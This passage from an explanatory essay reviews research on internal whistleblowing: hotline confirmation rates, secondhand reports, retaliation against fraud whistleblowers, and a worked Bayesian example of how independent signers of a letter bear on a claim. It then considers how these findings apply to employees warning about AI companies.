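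The figures also depend on the employer's judgement, since the company that receives a complaint decides whether it was right. Companies confirmed only 16% of retaliation claims in 2025, the lowest rate among the 24 types of complaint that NAVEX tracks. Retaliation is hard to prove because it depends on a manager's motives. Companies may also be reluctant to find against their own managers, and the data do not distinguish between these explanations.

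In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million earlier reports from the same provider, made to more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more internal reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and serious lawsuits. Welch wrote in Security Magazine that these companies had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the following three years and 20.4% less in settlements. Heavy use of a hotline may help managers fix problems early, or well-run companies may have both busy hotlines and few lawsuits. Either way, if OpenAI had told senators in 2024 that its integrity hotline was receiving many reports, that would not have been a bad sign in itself.

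In the same data, secondhand reports, from people who had heard about a problem but not experienced it, were 47.7% more likely than firsthand ones to be confirmed. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (2019) describes this result, which surprised the researchers. The increase is relative, so if a company confirmed 40% of firsthand reports, it would confirm about 59% of secondhand ones.

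Stubben, Burris and colleagues then ran experiments to find out why (*Not just hearsay and rumor*, 2024). Managers suspected that people reporting their own experience were acting in self-interest, but assumed that people reporting someone else's would pass on only legitimate concerns. Welch also suggested that many people with valid firsthand complaints keep quiet for fear of reprisal, while secondhand reporters check a story before passing it on. He still thought that when two people describe the same event, the firsthand account is likely to be more accurate.

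Confirmation is an imperfect measure of truth here. If managers trust secondhand reporters more, they may confirm more secondhand reports even when those reports are no more accurate. The same problem could inflate the gap between named and anonymous reports. Still, the result is a reason not to dismiss a claim just because it is secondhand. Daniel Kokotajlo's claim about Microsoft's test in India was secondhand, and Microsoft later conceded the main point.

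### What happened to employees who exposed fraud

The most quoted figure on the harm whistleblowers suffer for speaking out comes from Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, a draft of a paper that the *Journal of Finance* published the next year. They started with 2,171 shareholder class actions from 1996 to 2004, kept those against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, and removed suits that judges had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. Further exclusions left 216 alleged frauds. They then read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first brought each one to light.

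"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" found that employees brought the fraud to light in 17% of the cases it studied, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. In 45% of the employee cases, the employee was not individually named. Of the named employees, 82% alleged that they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their responsibilities change significantly.

These percentages are based on very few people. Seventeen per cent of 216 cases is about 37, and about 20 of those had a named employee. The 82% therefore represents 16 or 17 people. Even if those 20 employees were a random sample of all such whistleblowers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 93%.

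The employees in the study were far from a random sample. It leaves out employees whose companies silenced them, because those frauds never came out. It also leaves out Sherron Watkins, whom the press called the Enron whistleblower, because Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with exposing the fraud first. A fraud that an employee secretly leaked to a reporter could likewise count as one the media exposed. People who have lost their jobs also have more reason to sue and give interviews than people who suffered nothing, which would push the 82% up. But the employees who spoke had presumably decided that they could bear the consequences, so colleagues who kept quiet may have had more to fear.

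A more basic limitation is that the study has no comparable figure for unnamed employees, so the 82% cannot show how much being named increases the risk of retaliation. Like Beri and Baker's figure, it shows that retaliation is common among people whose disclosures became famous.

The researchers found more convincing evidence about the effect of financial rewards. In healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Successful claimants in the sample collected an average of $46.7 million each. The researchers found no sign that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protection for employees had made any difference, although their data covered only the first couple of years after Congress passed the Act.

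In a laboratory experiment described in *Whistleblower Protection*, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018) found that protecting whistleblowers led to more reports of misbehaviour. But some of the reports were unfounded, and these made the participants playing prosecutors less willing to investigate.

### Ten witnesses, or one witness ten times

The following example uses invented numbers to show what determines how much extra signers should raise an outsider's confidence that a claim is true.

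Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 1% chance that a company hid a failed safety test, which is odds of 1 to 99. An employee then says that it did. If employees are twice as likely to say this when it is true as when it is false, the statement doubles the odds. With *n* employees who each learned about the test separately, the rule is:

new odds = old odds × 2ⁿ

Ten such witnesses multiply the odds by 1,024. The odds become 1,024 to 99, a probability of about 91%, even though each witness alone is weak evidence.

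If only one of the ten knows anything about the test, and the other nine signed because they would believe whatever this colleague told them, their signatures add nothing, since they would have signed whether the story was true or false. The odds rise only to 2 to 99, a probability of about 2%. If four people saw the results and six heard about them, the factor is 16 and the probability is about 14%.

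The number of signers who saw the event themselves therefore matters most, but letters seldom include it and readers may not think to ask. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) reported four experiments in which people were as confident in a conclusion when many sources had taken it from one original as when it rested on independent originals. The finding is less secure than it sounds, because FORRT's *The Illusion of Consensus*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, which failed. Whether or not most people make this mistake, it is easy to count every name on a letter as a separate witness.

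The calculation so far also ignores everyone who did not sign. Suppose 1,000 employees read the letter, and each has a 2% chance of signing if the claim is true and a 1% chance if it is false. Each signature still doubles the odds that the claim is true. But about 20 people would be expected to sign if the claim is true and 10 if it is false, and only 10 did. When the 990 who did not sign are counted as well, the odds fall to less than a twentieth of what they were before the letter.

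Real silence is much weaker evidence than in this example, because most employees cannot know about a hidden test and those who do may have other reasons not to sign. But the example shows that a count of signatures means little without some idea of how many people had the chance to sign and how many of them could have known about the test.

### Beliefs, hidden facts and records

A letter is good evidence that many people inside a company hold a view, because each signer knows his or her own opinion firsthand. Ten engineers who are worried because one colleague persuaded them are still ten worried engineers. A letter is weaker evidence of a hidden fact, because the signers would need access to the fact and some independence from one another.

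A reader can trust an authentic record without trusting the person who delivers it. Suppose the outsider receives a log showing that the safety test failed, and the company confirms that the log is genuine. If such a log is 100 times as likely to exist when the test failed as when it did not, it multiplies the odds that the test failed by 100, which is a larger increase than six independent witnesses would produce in the example above.

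The honesty of the person who delivered a record still matters if nobody can establish that the record is genuine, or if that person left out other records that would change its meaning. A genuine record can also contain a weak finding, as the Instagram slides did. But outsiders can investigate these questions, and the company has the files it needs to answer them.

Research on complaints of abuse at work suggests that people who receive reports respond to corroboration. *Reject or Protect?* combines data on US government employees with five experiments, mainly to test whether recipients treat reports from women and men differently. It argues that recipients are less likely to act on a woman's report when there is little to corroborate it, and that this disadvantage disappears or reverses when documents or other witnesses back her up. Corroboration mattered most when the recipient did not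 already know the reporter to be credible, as is usual for a stranger reading about a technology company. The study also shows that a name can give the audience information irrelevant to whether the claim is true, such as the speaker's sex. The experiments with auditors did not test this drawback of naming.

### From accounting to technology risks

Some of these findings apply to technology companies better than others. The arithmetic of independent witnesses applies to any subject. Being able to question an anonymous source is probably useful in tech cases too, since reporters and regulators have much the same reasons for doubt as corporate investigators.

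Anonymous reports may fare worse in public disputes than in the experiments with auditors. Auditors investigated reports they found less credible, because investigating is their job. But a journalist can drop the story, and a newspaper reader who doubts an unnamed engineer will probably do nothing.

The confirmation rates apply poorly to tech whistleblowers' claims. In Stubben and Welch's data, 54.9% of reports concerned human resources and only 0.7% concerned accounting, so calling the work "fraud research" would be misleading. An investigator can often establish whether a manager took company property, and William Saunders's claim that engineers could have stolen OpenAI's models can be investigated in a similar way. Jacob Coxon's claim that humanity will probably lose control of AI is a forecast, which no internal investigation could confirm or refute today.

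Hotline figures are also useful only if the company might want to know about the problem being reported. When an employee reports a colleague for theft, the executives who read the report usually want the theft stopped too. Google's staff were objecting to a contract that their executives had chosen to sign, so a low rate of "confirmed" complaints about it would have shown only that the executives disagreed.

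The retaliation figures are the hardest to apply to AI employees. Leading AI researchers can often find new work more easily than an accountant who has accused an employer of fraud, though perhaps not the three whom OpenAI dismissed. Dismissed AI employees can also lose a large amount of unvested equity, which the 82% figure does not measure. Many of the employees in the fraud study could point to a law that their company had allegedly broken, but someone warning about a dangerous but lawful model may not be able to do so.
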